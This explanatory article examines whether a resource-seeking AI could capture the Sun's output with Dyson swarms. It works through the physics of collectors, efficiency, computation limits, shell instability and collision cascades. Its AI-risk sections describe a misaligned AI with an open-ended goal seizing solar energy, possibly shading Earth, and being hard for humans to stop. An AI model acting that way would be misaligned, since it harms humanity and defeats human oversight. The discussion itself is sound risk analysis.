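# Dyson spheres and partial solar collectors: could a resource-seeking AI capture the Sun's output?

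## What is a Dyson sphere, and why do people who study AI risk discuss it?

A Dyson sphere is any arrangement of structures around a star that captures a large share of the star's light. None is known to exist. The idea began in science fiction and entered astronomy in 1960. It is now a standard example in writing about the long-term future of artificial intelligence, used to illustrate both what a very capable AI might build and how Earth could perish without anyone intending it harm.

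Such a structure is appealing mostly because of how much power it could capture. The Sun's total power output, its solar luminosity, is about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, radiated in every direction. Earth's disc, as seen from the Sun, has 4.5 × 10^-10 times the area of a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit, so the planet receives less than one part in two billion of the light, or about 1.7 × 10^17 watts. Other planets and dust intercept small amounts, and the rest leaves the solar system.

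Humanity uses far less energy than even the sunlight that reaches Earth provides. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at 600 exajoules, or an average of 1.9 × 10^13 watts. That figure covers commercially traded fuels but not the firewood people gather for themselves, so 2 × 10^13 watts is a reasonable round number. The sunlight reaching Earth is roughly 9,000 times what humanity uses. The Sun's whole output is about 20 trillion times as much as humanity uses, so one second of it would cover present consumption for more than 600,000 years.

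### From a novel to a search for aliens

In Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937), civilisations across the galaxy ring their stars with artificial worlds and light traps until the whole galaxy grows dim. In *Dyson Sphere FAQ*, the futures researcher Anders Sandberg points to a possible forerunner of Stapledon, the scientist J. D. Bernal, who had imagined spherical colonies ten miles across and predicted that stars would one day be "turned into efficient heat engines".

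The physicist Freeman Dyson analyzed the fictional idea quantitatively in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), a paper of about one page in *Science*. Other researchers had just proposed listening for alien radio signals, which works only if the aliens are transmitting. Dyson wanted a sign that astronomers could look for even if the aliens were not trying to communicate.

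His reasoning starts from age. Industry develops very fast compared with the life of a star, so any civilisation that astronomers happen to find will probably be millions of years old, and Dyson assumed that it would have grown to the limits of its matter and energy. To see where those limits lie he used the solar system as a model. The matter within reach is essentially Jupiter, at 2 × 10^27 kilograms, and the energy is the output of the Sun. He then checked whether using all of it was absurd:

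- Growth of 1 percent a year multiplies population and industry by a factor of 10^12 in about 3,000 years, which is nothing on an astronomical timescale.
- Taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would cost about 10^44 ergs (10^37 joules), as much as the Sun radiates in 800 years.
- Jupiter's mass, spread over a shell at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, comes to about two tonnes per square metre. Depending on density that is a layer 2 to 3 metres thick, enough for a habitat and the machinery to run it.

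A structure that absorbs all of a star's light heats up until it radiates the same power away, so its temperature depends on its distance from the star. For a dark shell of radius r, the temperature is T = (L / 4πr²σ)^(1/4), where L is the star's luminosity and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates a surface's temperature to the power it radiates. At twice Earth's distance from the Sun, T is about 278 kelvin, or 5 °C. At Earth's distance, it is about 394 kelvin, or 120 °C. Some retellings put the habitable shell too close to the Sun; Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere* moves it in to Earth's orbit. An object at 200 to 300 kelvin glows in the infrared at wavelengths around 10 microns, which Earth's atmosphere lets through. Dyson therefore proposed that astronomers use existing telescopes to look for dark objects the size of a planet's orbit, each shining in the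 infrared as strongly as the star hidden inside.

How much does the argument establish? I think rather less than its reputation suggests, though what it does establish is solid.

The figures show that no law of physics forbids the project and that a growing industry could reach the necessary scale quickly compared with the lifetime of a star, but they do not show that growth will last that long. World energy demand has risen sixfold in 75 years, or about 2.4 percent a year, according to the Energy Institute, and it rose 1.7 percent in 2025. If it kept growing at 1.7 percent a year, in about 540 years it would equal all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and in about 1,800 years it would equal the Sun's entire output. These dates are extrapolations and mean nothing if growth stops for good before then.

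Jupiter is a poor source of building material because it consists mostly of hydrogen and helium. Sandberg estimates that the usable matter in all the planets would provide about 600 kilograms per square metre for a sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun, and that the inner planets, the Moon and the asteroids alone would provide about 42. That would be thin for a habitable crust but ample for solar collectors.

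"I do not argue that this is what will happen in our system", Dyson wrote, only that it may have happened elsewhere. The argument that an AI would capture the Sun's output therefore needs support that his paper does not supply.

### Shells, swarms and bubbles

Dyson described a Dyson sphere as a "loose collection or swarm of objects traveling on independent orbits around the star". Most people instead picture a solid ball with a star inside, an image he disliked. His description comes from a reply he wrote within months of his 1960 paper, in which he also called a solid shell or ring "mechanically impossible"; the astronomer Jason Wright (2020) quotes it in a review of the subject. In a 1998 recording, Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*, Dyson recalled that he had written of an "artificial biosphere", meaning only an inhabited region, and that science fiction writers took this for a rigid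 object. Their misreading was somewhat understandable, because the 1960 paper does describe a spherical shell and gives its thickness in metres. Dyson did not altogether approve of the name either.

The term "Dyson sphere" covers three designs. The version from film and television is a solid shell, which would need enormous strength. The star's gravity also exerts no net pull on a uniform shell around it, so nothing would keep the shell centred, and a small push would set it drifting towards the star.

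A Dyson swarm consists of separate collectors, each in its own orbit around a star. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) considers swarms of many small reflecting discs as well as swarms of a few discs far wider than the star.

The reflectors in a Dyson bubble hover instead of orbiting, because the pressure of sunlight pushes each one outwards as hard as gravity pulls it in. To hover around the Sun, a reflector can weigh only about a gram per square metre, roughly a hundredth of the weight of office paper.

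The swarm matters most for the question of AI because a builder can assemble it piece by piece. Sandberg notes that it requires no exotic materials, just the long-term deployment of more and more collectors. Each collector can deliver power as soon as it is in place, so the builder doesn't have to commit to the whole sphere before getting anything back. A swarm that blocks 1 percent of the sky as seen from the Sun (a covering fraction of 0.01) intercepts 3.8 × 10^24 watts, about 200 billion times what humanity uses now.

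Discussions of these structures often refer to the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilisations by the power they control. A Type II civilisation controls the whole output of its star, and a Type III civilisation controls that of its galaxy. In Carl Sagan's later version, which Wright describes, Type 1 is 10^16 watts and each further step multiplies the power by 10^10. Humanity today is at about 0.73 on that scale.

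### What AI adds to the argument

In Dyson's paper, the pressure to expand comes from population growth, whereas in the AI version it comes from the AI's goal. Explaining how requires a few definitions.

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers or humanity would want it to have. It need not be hostile or superintelligent.

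Goals also differ in how many resources they can use. An open-ended goal, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, can always be advanced further with more resources, because there is always another digit and computing it takes energy and hardware. A satiable goal can be fully met with limited resources, after which more add nothing. For example, an ordinary laptop can calculate the first million digits of pi.

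Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as energy and matter. For example, an AI calculating pi and an AI trying to manufacture as many cars as possible could both do more with more energy. If the claim is right, we can predict some of what such systems would do without knowing their goals in detail. This is a large part of why the claim appeals to people who worry about AI, since they expect to be unsure what goals an advanced system has.

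People who study AI risk discuss the Sun because it is by far the largest supply of energy nearby. Reactors on Earth could not replace it at this scale, because nearly all the energy anyone uses ends up as waste heat, which a planet can shed only by getting hotter. Sandberg makes the same point about fusion, arguing that however cheap it became, enough of it would eventually require a cooling system on the scale of a Dyson sphere. An AI with an open-ended need for power would therefore have reason to move its industry into space, where it can keep adding surface to radiate heat. None of this requires new physics, which helps explain why the Dyson sphere became the usual example rather than something more exotic.

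A misaligned AI would not necessarily build a Dyson sphere. If it had a goal it could satisfy with limited resources, it could do a great deal of damage and have no use for the Sun's output. People might also want a swarm for themselves, or competing firms and states might each add collectors because their rivals were doing so.

### Two worries and a chain of claims

People who raise the subject have two different outcomes in mind, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

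One risk is that Earth would lose its sunlight. If enough collectors orbited closer to the Sun than Earth does, they would shade the planet, and life that depends on sunlight would die, including humans. This would be a side effect of construction, so it could happen even if nobody wanted it.

The other is that the Sun's resources go permanently to ends that nobody would endorse. If the builder left a gap so that Earth kept all of its light, it would lose less than one part in two billion of the Sun's output, though people dispute whether an AI would accept even that. If it did, people would go on living under a normal sky while the rest of the Sun's output for billions of years went to computing digits of pi. How bad that is depends on what one thinks the future could otherwise have held. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive may find it tolerable, but for anyone hoping for a large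 and flourishing civilisation beyond Earth, it may be nearly as great a loss as extinction.

Either outcome depends on four conditions. It must be possible to capture much of the Sun's output. It must also be possible to build the collectors quickly. Estimates of the time needed vary widely, though Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's study of dismantling the planet Mercury gives a figure of decades. Some system must have goals the energy would serve, and must act on them. The last condition is that no human or machine stops it.

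Earth would lose its sunlight only if the builder also left no gap for it and supplied no light in some other way. Speed differs from the other conditions because neither outcome requires it. A swarm that took ten thousand years to build could still lead to either outcome, but its opponents would have that long to notice it and respond.

One also can't simply multiply the probabilities of the four claims, because an AI that could turn a planet into solar collectors within decades would probably also be very hard to stop. Anyone who accepts the claim about speed should therefore raise their estimate for the claim about resistance. Someone who gives each claim an even chance and treats them as independent gets about a 6 percent chance that all four are true. If stopping such an AI were close to hopeless, even odds on the other three claims would give about 12 percent.

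## How much of the Sun's output could a partial swarm capture and use?

The power available from a swarm is the product of three numbers:

usable power = covering fraction × efficiency × solar luminosity

If no collector shades another, the covering fraction is the collectors' combined area A divided by the area of a Sun-centered sphere whose radius r is their distance from the Sun, or A / (4πr²). Efficiency is the share of the intercepted light converted to electricity or another usable form. The Sun's luminosity is fixed, so a designer can choose only the covering fraction and the efficiency.

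Very small covering fractions already deliver a lot. Smith (2021), in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, calculated the collecting area at Earth's distance that would match humanity's energy use in 2019, which he put at 18.5 terawatts. With perfect conversion, 1.35 × 10^10 square metres would do. That is a square about 116 kilometres on a side, or 5 parts in 10^14 of the full sphere. (Smith's abstract also mentions 0.74 to 2.77 percent of the Sun's output. Those percentages cannot be the share captured, because even the lower one would supply about 150 billion times what humanity used that year.)

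Existing solar panels in Earth orbit cover far less area than even that square. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, estimated their total area at very roughly a tenth of a square kilometre.

### Closer collectors can be smaller, but they run hotter

Sunlight spreads out as it travels, so a square metre of collector at half the distance from the Sun receives four times the light. A builder short of material therefore has a strong reason to place collectors closer in, although they get hotter there. The table gives distances in astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is Earth's distance from the Sun.

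| Distance from the Sun | Sunlight per square metre | Area of a full sphere | Temperature of a full shell | Temperature of a lone collector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 AU | 136,000 W | 2.8 × 10^21 m² | 1,245 K | 1,047 K |
| 0.39 AU (Mercury) | 9,100 W | 4.2 × 10^22 m² | 633 K | 532 K |
| 1 AU (Earth) | 1,360 W | 2.8 × 10^23 m² | 394 K | 331 K |
| 2 AU | 340 W | 1.1 × 10^24 m² | 278 K | 234 K |

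The shell temperatures follow from the same energy balance as for Dyson's shell, with each square metre radiating σT⁴ watts. Only the outer face sheds heat, because radiation from the inner face lands on another part of the shell or on the Sun. At 1 AU, σT⁴ must therefore equal the incoming 1,360 watts, which gives the 394 K in the table. Sunlight weakens with the square of the distance and T depends on its fourth root, so the temperature falls with the square root of the distance, halving when the shell is four times as far out.

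A lone collector in a sparse swarm has open space on both sides. With twice the radiating surface it runs about 16 percent cooler.

The same formula shows that a shell becomes impractical very close to the Sun or very far from it. *In Search of Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence Through Dyson Sphere-like structures* (2024) puts a 3,000 K shell, at about the temperature where solid materials melt, at 0.017 AU and a 30 K shell at 170 AU, far beyond Neptune.

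Heat stops ordinary solar cells from working long before it melts them. Commercial panels lose 0.3 to 0.5 percent of their output for every degree above 25 °C (Scharf 2026, *The Interplanetary Habitable Zone*). If that loss stayed linear, panels would produce nothing at between 225 and 360 °C, and a lone collector at Mercury's distance would be at about 260 °C. Cells designed for heat might do better. *High-temperature photovoltaics for solar-electric Oberth maneuvers* (2026), a feasibility study for fast spacecraft, assumes in its baseline design that panels can run at about 400 °C at 0.3 AU, inside Mercury's orbit, but this is not demonstrated performance.

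Heat is one of the reasons Smith prefers to build at Mars. A collector there needs about 15 times the area of one at Mercury for the same light. (Smith gives 23, but his table places Mars at 1.88 AU. That number is the length of the Martian year in Earth years, and the planet's actual distance is 1.52 AU.)

### What a millionth, a hundredth and the whole would take

The other obvious site is Mercury's orbit, because the planet could supply the material. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) proposes building there from Mercury's material and assumes that a third of the intercepted energy remains after being concentrated, converted and beamed to where the builder needs it. The next table uses that efficiency and rounds present human power use to 2 × 10^13 watts.

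| Covering fraction | Collector area | Usable power | Multiple of human use | Mass at 3.92 kg/m² | Mass at 7.9 g/m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 4.2 × 10^16 m² | 1.3 × 10^20 W | 6.3 million | 1.7 × 10^17 kg | 3.3 × 10^14 kg |
| 1 percent | 4.2 × 10^20 m² | 1.3 × 10^24 W | 63 billion | 1.7 × 10^21 kg | 3.3 × 10^18 kg |
| 100 percent | 4.2 × 10^22 m² | 1.3 × 10^26 W | 6.3 trillion | 1.7 × 10^23 kg | 3.3 × 10^20 kg |

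Armstrong and Sandberg get the heavier areal density by spreading half of Mercury's mass over the whole sphere, which would make a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. They consider this ample. Their preferred collector is a mirror of film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, stretched over a network of struts. Iron film that thin weighs 7.9 grams per square metre, not counting the struts, and covering the full sphere with it would take 0.1 percent of Mercury's mass. That iron would form a ball about 430 kilometres across, and the iron for the one-millionth swarm would form a ball just over 4 kilometres across.

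The forum question *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?* asks whether a sphere made from the solar system's material would have to block most of the Sun. By these figures, the amount of material does not limit coverage, provided the collectors can be this thin.

*Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024) questions whether a collector thinner than a few millimetres could gather and carry away power at kilowatts per square metre. Three millimetres of silicon has a mass of about 7 kilograms per square metre, so a full sphere of it at Mercury's distance from the Sun would have nine-tenths of Mercury's mass.

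Part of the disagreement comes from comparing mirrors, which only have to reflect light, with solar panels, which have to carry off current and heat. But a mirror is useless without an engine at its focus, and the engine needs radiators. In the 1 percent swarm above, conversion loses two-thirds of the energy, or about 2.5 × 10^24 watts. Radiators at 500 K, emitting from both faces, would need about 3.6 × 10^20 square metres to shed that heat, or 85 percent of the area of the mirrors. A radiator would probably weigh a good deal more than bare film because heat has to travel across it.

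The lightest column of the table is therefore a lower bound, and a realistic swarm probably falls somewhere between the two. This matters mainly for a complete sphere, because even with collectors three millimetres thick, a swarm covering 1 percent of the sky would need less than 1 percent of Mercury's mass.

The bottom row also assumes that collectors never shade each other. Their orbits would have to cross, and Armstrong and Sandberg accept that some collectors would block others, though they expect well-designed orbits to keep the problem manageable. Wright models the worse case, in which collectors avoid collisions but make no effort to avoid shadows. If their combined area is τ times that of the full sphere, they catch a fraction 1 − e^(−τ) of the light, so each added collector increases the total by less than the one before. The loss is small for a small swarm, which at τ = 0.01 catches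 0.995 percent of the light instead of 1 percent. At τ = 1, however, the swarm catches only 63 percent, and reaching 99 percent takes 4.6 times the collector area of a full sphere. At the heavier areal density, that would require more than twice the mass of Mercury.

### Turning sunlight into useful energy

In a solar cell, light knocks electrons loose inside a semiconductor. Light particles with less energy than a threshold called the semiconductor's band gap produce no electricity, and those with more lose the surplus as heat. A cell made of one material can therefore convert at most about a third of ordinary sunlight into electricity, even when it is cool.

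*The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) extends this kind of calculation to a whole sphere. According to pv magazine, the upper limit is 25 percent at 1 AU, with the cells at about 400 K. The cells would also need a black coating to help them shed heat, since a bare semiconductor radiates poorly and would get even hotter.

Peters's worked example is a partial swarm that covers 22 percent of a sphere at 2.13 AU and delivers 4 percent of the Sun's power, so its efficiency is about 18 percent. It uses 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon, a little under half a kilogram per square metre. At Earth's distance, the same silicon could cover the entire sphere and, at the 25 percent ceiling, yield about six times as much power. Peters puts his swarm farther out partly to protect Earth.

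A heat engine extracts work from heat as it flows from something hot to something cold. Its efficiency cannot exceed the Carnot limit, 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with both temperatures in kelvin. If mirrors heat a receiver to 1,500 K and the radiators run at 500 K, the limit is 67 percent. Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of one-third is half of that limit, which looks reasonable, although it also has to cover losses in beaming. Heat engines also suit orbits near the Sun better than solar cells do, because only the receiver and the radiators have to withstand high temperatures.

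The thermodynamic limit is higher than the efficiency of either technology. Sunlight comes from a surface at about 5,770 K, so a shell at 394 K could in principle convert 93 percent of its energy into work. To approach that limit, the collector would have to avoid radiating back towards the Sun. Wright cites optical circulators, which act as one-way valves for light, as evidence that this is physically possible. He also tries a stricter formula for engines that run at full power instead of infinitely slowly, 1 − √(T_cold/T_hot), which gives 74 percent for the same shell.

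The swarm would still have to release waste heat. Sunlight carries entropy, roughly a measure of how disordered its energy is. Entropy cannot be destroyed, so the collector has to send it back out by releasing some energy as heat. The energy it puts to use mostly becomes heat too, so a computer that draws a kilowatt of power gives off a kilowatt of heat. Storing the surplus energy would not help for long because, as Wright notes, the swarm would soon hold enough to break itself apart.

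A swarm that uses its power on the spot has to radiate all of it as heat. The builder could avoid radiating some of it by sending energy away as a radio or laser beam, or by turning it into matter, such as antimatter. In his 2020 review, Wright calculates that an ideal shell at 1 AU that exported all its work would cool to about 160 K.

### What the energy could compute

Computation is a natural use for a Dyson sphere, because computers can use any amount of power and their only waste is heat. Whenever a computer erases a bit, it must give off at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is 3.8 × 10^-21 joules per bit at 394 K.

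At that energy per operation, a full shell at 1 AU could perform about 10^47 bit operations per second, a figure Wright gave in 2020. His 2023 paper raised the formula's result by a third, because thermal radiation carries off a third more entropy per joule than the simpler calculation assumed. A swarm that caught 1 percent of the light and ran at the same temperature could perform about 10^45. Real computers use far more energy per operation, so these figures are upper limits. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might exceed them, but Wright notes that such a computer would still produce entropy when it corrected its errors.

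A colder computer uses less energy per bit, so a larger, more distant shell can compute more with the same sunlight. The gain is small because temperature falls slowly with distance, so doubling the rate of computation takes about 16 times the area. A shell cooled to about 4 K, close to the temperature of the background starlight, could reach 10^49 operations per second, but it would have to sit nearly 10,000 AU from the Sun. Jupiter's whole mass spread over a sphere that size comes to less than a tenth of a gram per square metre, so little that sunlight would push it away.

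Robert Bradbury proposed a "Matrioshka brain", named after Russian dolls, in which nested shells each compute with the waste heat of the one inside. Wright found that nesting gains nothing for an ideal computer. At the Landauer limit, a single shell at temperature T computes at a rate proportional to 1/T − 1/T_Sun. If a hotter shell at T₁ sits inside an outer one at T₂, the inner shell contributes 1/T₁ − 1/T_Sun and the outer one 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. The T₁ terms cancel in the sum, leaving 1/T₂ − 1/T_Sun, the same rate the outer shell could reach alone. With imperfect engines, adding the inner shell lowers the total rate.

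That result depends on the computers being nearly perfect, however. Wright allows that for computers running well above the Landauer limit, the energy needed per operation may not fall with temperature. In that case, the amount of computation depends on the power delivered at each shell. Because each shell can reuse the energy given off by the one inside it, the five shells in Wright's example, at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K, together put 3.56 times the Sun's luminosity to use. A Matrioshka brain could therefore still make sense with realistic hardware, but its outer shells would have to be much larger than its inner ones. Adding a 300 K shell around a 1,000 K one raises the useful power from 0.83 to 1.53 times the Sun's output, but the new shell needs more than 120 times the area of the old one.

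Wright advises a builder with limited material to keep the swarm close to the Sun, even though collectors run hotter there. Moving a collector from 1 AU to 0.1 AU gives it 100 times the light, while its maximum (Carnot) efficiency falls only from 93 to 78 percent. Computing takes more energy per operation at higher temperatures, but the same move still allows about 27 times as many operations per second. In theory, a single satellite would supply the most power at about 1.6 solar radii from the Sun's centre. Nothing solid would survive there, so in practice the best distance is the closest the machinery can withstand. As the swarm grows and its collectors begin to shade one another, spreading outwards becomes more effective. Wright expects a nearly complete swarm to have a total collector area a few times that of the sphere it occupies.

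He adds that real builders would face constraints nobody can guess today. Using solar cells, for example, moves the best orbit outwards. But collectors that use mirrors and heat engines need less material in orbits well inside Earth's, which would put them between Earth and the Sun.

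## Would such a structure hold together?

The main danger to a swarm is that its collectors will collide. Moving them closer to the Sun saves material but also makes them travel faster. A solid shell avoids this danger because it is a single piece, but it fails for other reasons.

### Why a solid shell fails

A planet stays in orbit because it moves sideways fast enough to keep missing the Sun. A shell can't do this everywhere. Even if it spins, its poles stand still, and nothing there counteracts gravity. The pieces of the shell have to hold one another up by pressing together, like the stones of a dome. In a shell that doesn't spin, the stress is

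stress = GMρ / 2R

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, ρ is the density of the material and R is the shell's radius. The thickness cancels out, because a shell twice as thick is twice as strong but also twice as heavy. At Earth's distance from the Sun, a steel shell would have to bear about 3,500 gigapascals, roughly a thousand times what very strong steel can take.

A thin shell would fail even sooner by buckling, the way an empty drinks can crumples when squeezed. Resistance to buckling depends on stiffness. Wright calculated that a shell 10 metres thick and as dense as water would need a material about a billion times as stiff as carbyne, a chain of carbon atoms that he describes as the strongest material known. The shell's radius doesn't affect this requirement. A thicker, lighter shell would need less stiffness, but one 100 kilometres thick with a tenth of the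 density of water would still need a material about ten thousand times stiffer than carbon bonds allow. At Earth's distance such a shell would also have 1.4 times the mass of the Sun, so its own gravity would crush it.

Even an unbreakable shell would drift, because the Sun exerts no net pull on it. If the Sun is closer to one side, two equally narrow cones extending from it in opposite directions meet the shell at different distances. The patch of shell inside each cone grows in proportion to the square of its distance from the Sun, but gravity on each kilogram of the patch weakens by the same factor, so the two pulls are equal and opposite. The same is true in every direction, so the pulls cancel across the whole shell.

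Sunlight wouldn't keep the shell centred either. Wright points out that the Sun's light carries equal momentum in all directions, so a closed shell that absorbs all of it gets no net push, whatever its shape. A uniform shell at Earth's distance that started drifting at one metre per second would hit the Sun after about 4,700 years. A real shell would have heavier patches, and the Sun would pull harder on a heavy patch as it came closer, so the drift would speed up.

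The builder could push the shell back with thrusters, but these need propellant. Wright considered a shell with the mass of Jupiter that uses its own material as propellant to resist the pull of a Jupiter-sized planet 1 AU away. The shell would consume itself within a few centuries, even if the Sun's entire output powered the thrusters. A lighter shell, or one without large planets nearby, would last much longer.

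The rule that shells drift has one known exception. James Clerk Maxwell showed in 1856 that a uniform solid ring around Saturn would be unstable. McInnes (2025), in *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable*, found that when two large masses orbit each other, a uniform ring or shell around the smaller one can be stable under certain conditions. Live Science's *Dyson spheres could really exist* describes the requirement as a system with at least two stars. The Sun has no companion star and is far larger than any planet, so the result does not apply to a shell around it. The result also covers only drifting, and a shell that stayed centred could still buckle.

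### Holding reflectors up with sunlight

The thinner a shell is, the less the Sun's gravity pulls on each square metre of it, and the pressure of sunlight can fully support a shell that is thin enough. Its parts then don't need to be joined, so it could be built as separate sheets, which is the idea behind a Dyson bubble.

Sunlight carries momentum, so it pushes on whatever it hits. At a distance r from the Sun, each square metre facing it receives L/4πr² watts, where L is the solar luminosity. Dividing by the speed of light, c, gives the force on a surface that absorbs the light. A perfect mirror feels twice that force because it also sends the light back, so the push on it is L/2πr²c. Gravity pulls on the same square metre with a force of GMσ/r², where σ is the areal density. Setting the two equal gives

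σ = L / (2πGMc)

At 1.53 grams per square metre, the push of sunlight on a mirror balances the Sun's gravity, and the mirror can hover. This figure is the same at any distance because both forces weaken with the square of the distance, so a mirror that can hover at Mercury's distance can also hover at Neptune's. A surface that absorbs light gets half the push, so it must weigh half as much to hover.

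In theory, a mirror can meet this limit fairly easily. Aluminium film stays reflective at a thickness of only 15 nanometres, where it weighs 0.04 grams per square metre, leaving most of the allowance for a frame. The limit would be much harder to meet with a solar panel, because it absorbs light and weighs more than bare film. The iron mirrors that Armstrong and Sandberg considered, at 7.9 grams per square metre, are about five times too heavy to hover and would have to orbit.

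A balance of forces doesn't guarantee stability, however. Far from the Sun, a hovering mirror that gets a small nudge keeps drifting, because the forces balance wherever it goes. Near the Sun, the mirror is unstable, because some of the light arrives at a slant from the edges of the Sun's disc, which weakens its push. If the mirror drifts outwards, the light strikes it more squarely, the push grows relative to gravity, and the mirror accelerates away; if it drifts inwards, it falls. McInnes's later paper, *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, finds a similar runaway for a flat, uniform disc much wider than the Sun.

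He also found two arrangements that correct themselves. One is a very wide reflector with nearly all its mass in a ring around the rim. When the ring is close to the Sun, gravity pulls each part of it mostly sideways, and these pulls cancel out. The remaining pull towards the Sun is weak, so the light pushes the reflector back out. If the reflector drifts too far out, gravity exceeds the push from the light and draws it back in. This works only if the reflector hovers more than about 0.71 times the ring's radius from the Sun. If it hovers any closer, the ring slides off to one side.

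McInnes estimates that such a reflector could intercept up to a third of the star's light, which seems too high. Seen from the star, a reflector at the closest stable distance extends 55 degrees from its centre in every direction, so it would intercept 21 percent of the light. A third is the right figure for the force on the reflector, as a fraction of the total momentum the starlight carries away each second.

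The other self-correcting arrangement is a dense cloud of small reflectors. Reflectors near the Sun shade those behind them, so the push of sunlight falls faster with distance than gravity does. A reflector that drifts outwards therefore falls back, and one that drifts inwards is pushed out again. The cloud's own gravity helps too, because a reflector farther out has more of the cloud beneath it pulling it in. However, the outer reflectors must be lighter because they have less sunlight to hold them up. Where the cloud has dimmed direct sunlight to 37 percent, a reflector can weigh only 0.56 grams per square metre.

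A dense cloud also copes better with changes in the Sun, which is slowly getting brighter. It would expand a little and settle into a new balance. In a sparse bubble, any increase in brightness upsets the balance at every distance, and Lacki (2025) estimates in *Ground to Dust* that unsteered reflectors would leave the solar system within about 100,000 years.

These results show that passive stability is possible in principle, but they don't amount to a workable design. McInnes assumed rigid, perfect mirrors that always face the same way, and he tested only small displacements. A real wide reflector would be too thin to resist gravity pulling its rim inward. He suggests countering this by spinning the disc and varying its weight and reflectivity from centre to edge, but the forces on such a disc would differ from those he analysed. For the cloud, he treated scattered light as a constant outward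 push, and even this rough approximation showed that it could destabilise the outer edge. His uniform cloud also fills the region nearest the Sun, which would be too hot for reflectors.

### What happens when collectors collide

Orbiting collectors don't need impossible strength or extreme lightness. According to McInnes's analysis, a collector's orbit is stable unless the collector is so light that it nearly hovers. However, having so many collectors in orbit causes problems.

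A swarm needs orbits at every tilt to catch light leaving the Sun in every direction. But any two circular orbits of the same size around the Sun cross at two points. At Earth's distance, the collectors travel at 30 kilometres per second, so two whose paths cross at right angles would collide at 42 kilometres per second.

Lacki, an astronomer with the Breakthrough Listen project, worked out how long a collector can expect to survive. In words, the collision time is roughly the orbital period divided by the covering fraction. Leaving out a factor for the collectors' shape, the fuller version is

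t_coll ≈ (t_orb / 2πF) × (d / R) × (v / u)

where t_orb is the orbital period, F is the covering fraction, d is the depth of the swarm from its inner to its outer edge, R is its average distance from the star, v is the orbital speed and u is the typical speed of the collectors relative to one another. In a fully randomised swarm whose depth is comparable to its radius, the last two factors are about 1. A full swarm at Earth's distance then has a collision time of one year divided by 2π, or 0.16 years. That is the average wait for any given collector. With so many collectors, the first crash somewhere in the swarm would come almost at once.

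The swarm would last less than 0.16 years because wreckage would destroy it first. When two collectors collide at these speeds, they break into fragments too small to shatter another collector, but each fragment blasts a crater in any collector it hits. Some of the pieces thrown out are large enough to shatter a whole collector. Each collision therefore adds more dangerous debris, and the destruction accelerates. In Lacki's simulations, this cascade destroys most of a full swarm at Earth's distance in about 0.0063 years, or a little over two days.

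He compared this with a very sparse swarm of 340 objects, each as wide as Earth, roughly the number needed for a distant observer in any direction to see one cross the star. The table gives his figures for these two cases and results calculated from his formulas for three others.

| Randomised swarm | Covering fraction | Average time until a collector is hit | Time for the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
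| Full, at Mercury's distance | 1 | 14 days | 6 hours |
| Full, at Earth's distance | 1 | 0.16 years (58 days) | 0.0063 years (2.3 days) |
| 1 percent, at Mercury's distance | 0.01 | 3.9 years | 26 days |
| 1 percent, at Earth's distance | 0.01 | 16 years | 7 to 8 months |
| 340 Earth-sized objects, at Earth's distance | 1.5 × 10^-7 | 1 million years | 41,000 years |

In the sparse case the cascade can't begin until two objects happen to meet, which would take around 3,000 years.

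The cascade times are rough estimates, less certain than the collision times, which depend mostly on geometry. Lacki's model treats the swarm as evenly mixed flat plates that all have the same strength and collide at the same speed, and it ignores the energy lost in each crash. It also assumes collectors about two and a half times as tough as engineers usually assume for satellites today. Much tougher materials would slow the cascade but not prevent it, because collisions at typical speeds in the inner solar system carry more energy than the chemical bonds of any solid can withstand.

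Collectors at Mercury's distance would collide more often and with greater force, which is a drawback of building close to the Sun. If control of a full swarm failed there, its operators would have hours to respond instead of days.

### Keeping a swarm in order

Lacki argues that a builder who wanted a swarm to last would arrange the collectors in circular belts rather than scatter them at random. Each belt would be at a slightly different distance from the star and tilted only slightly more than its neighbour. Collectors in neighbouring belts would then move at almost the same speed and in almost the same direction, so any collisions between them would be gentle.

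This order is fragile because small differences in speed spread each belt out until it overlaps the next. Gentle bumps then pass momentum between belts and gradually mix up the orbits, until the collisions become violent. Lacki thinks this could destroy the swarm within perhaps tens of collision times once the belts overlap. Wide gaps between groups of belts would help keep the collisions from spreading, but the collectors within each group would be more crowded. A dense swarm might need many millions of belts, and then orbits less than a millionth out of round could be enough to make them cross.

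Light pressure could also keep collectors apart by holding their orbits in parallel planes, which would avoid the crossings that come with tilted orbits. McInnes mentions this as possible in principle.

The planets' gravity would disrupt even a perfectly ordered swarm. Over about 150,000 years, Jupiter could turn a steeply tilted circular orbit at Earth's distance into a long, narrow one closer to Jupiter's plane, which would cross the paths of other collectors. This process, called the Lidov–Kozai effect, acts only on orbits tilted by more than about 39 degrees. Lacki expects Jupiter to destroy an unattended swarm at Earth's distance in a few hundred thousand years. A builder could keep all the orbits below the critical angle and still cover up to 63 percent of the sky. Jupiter would stretch these flatter orbits less, by about 1 percent, but that is close to the point at which collisions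 start to break collectors.

Very thin collectors use the least material but have a more immediate problem, because sunlight can easily shift their orbits. They therefore need the most steering. By Lacki's formula, uneven light pressure could substantially change the orbit of a mirror weighing 7.9 grams per square metre in as little as one or two orbits, compared with at least 800 orbits for collectors weighing 3.92 kilograms per square metre.

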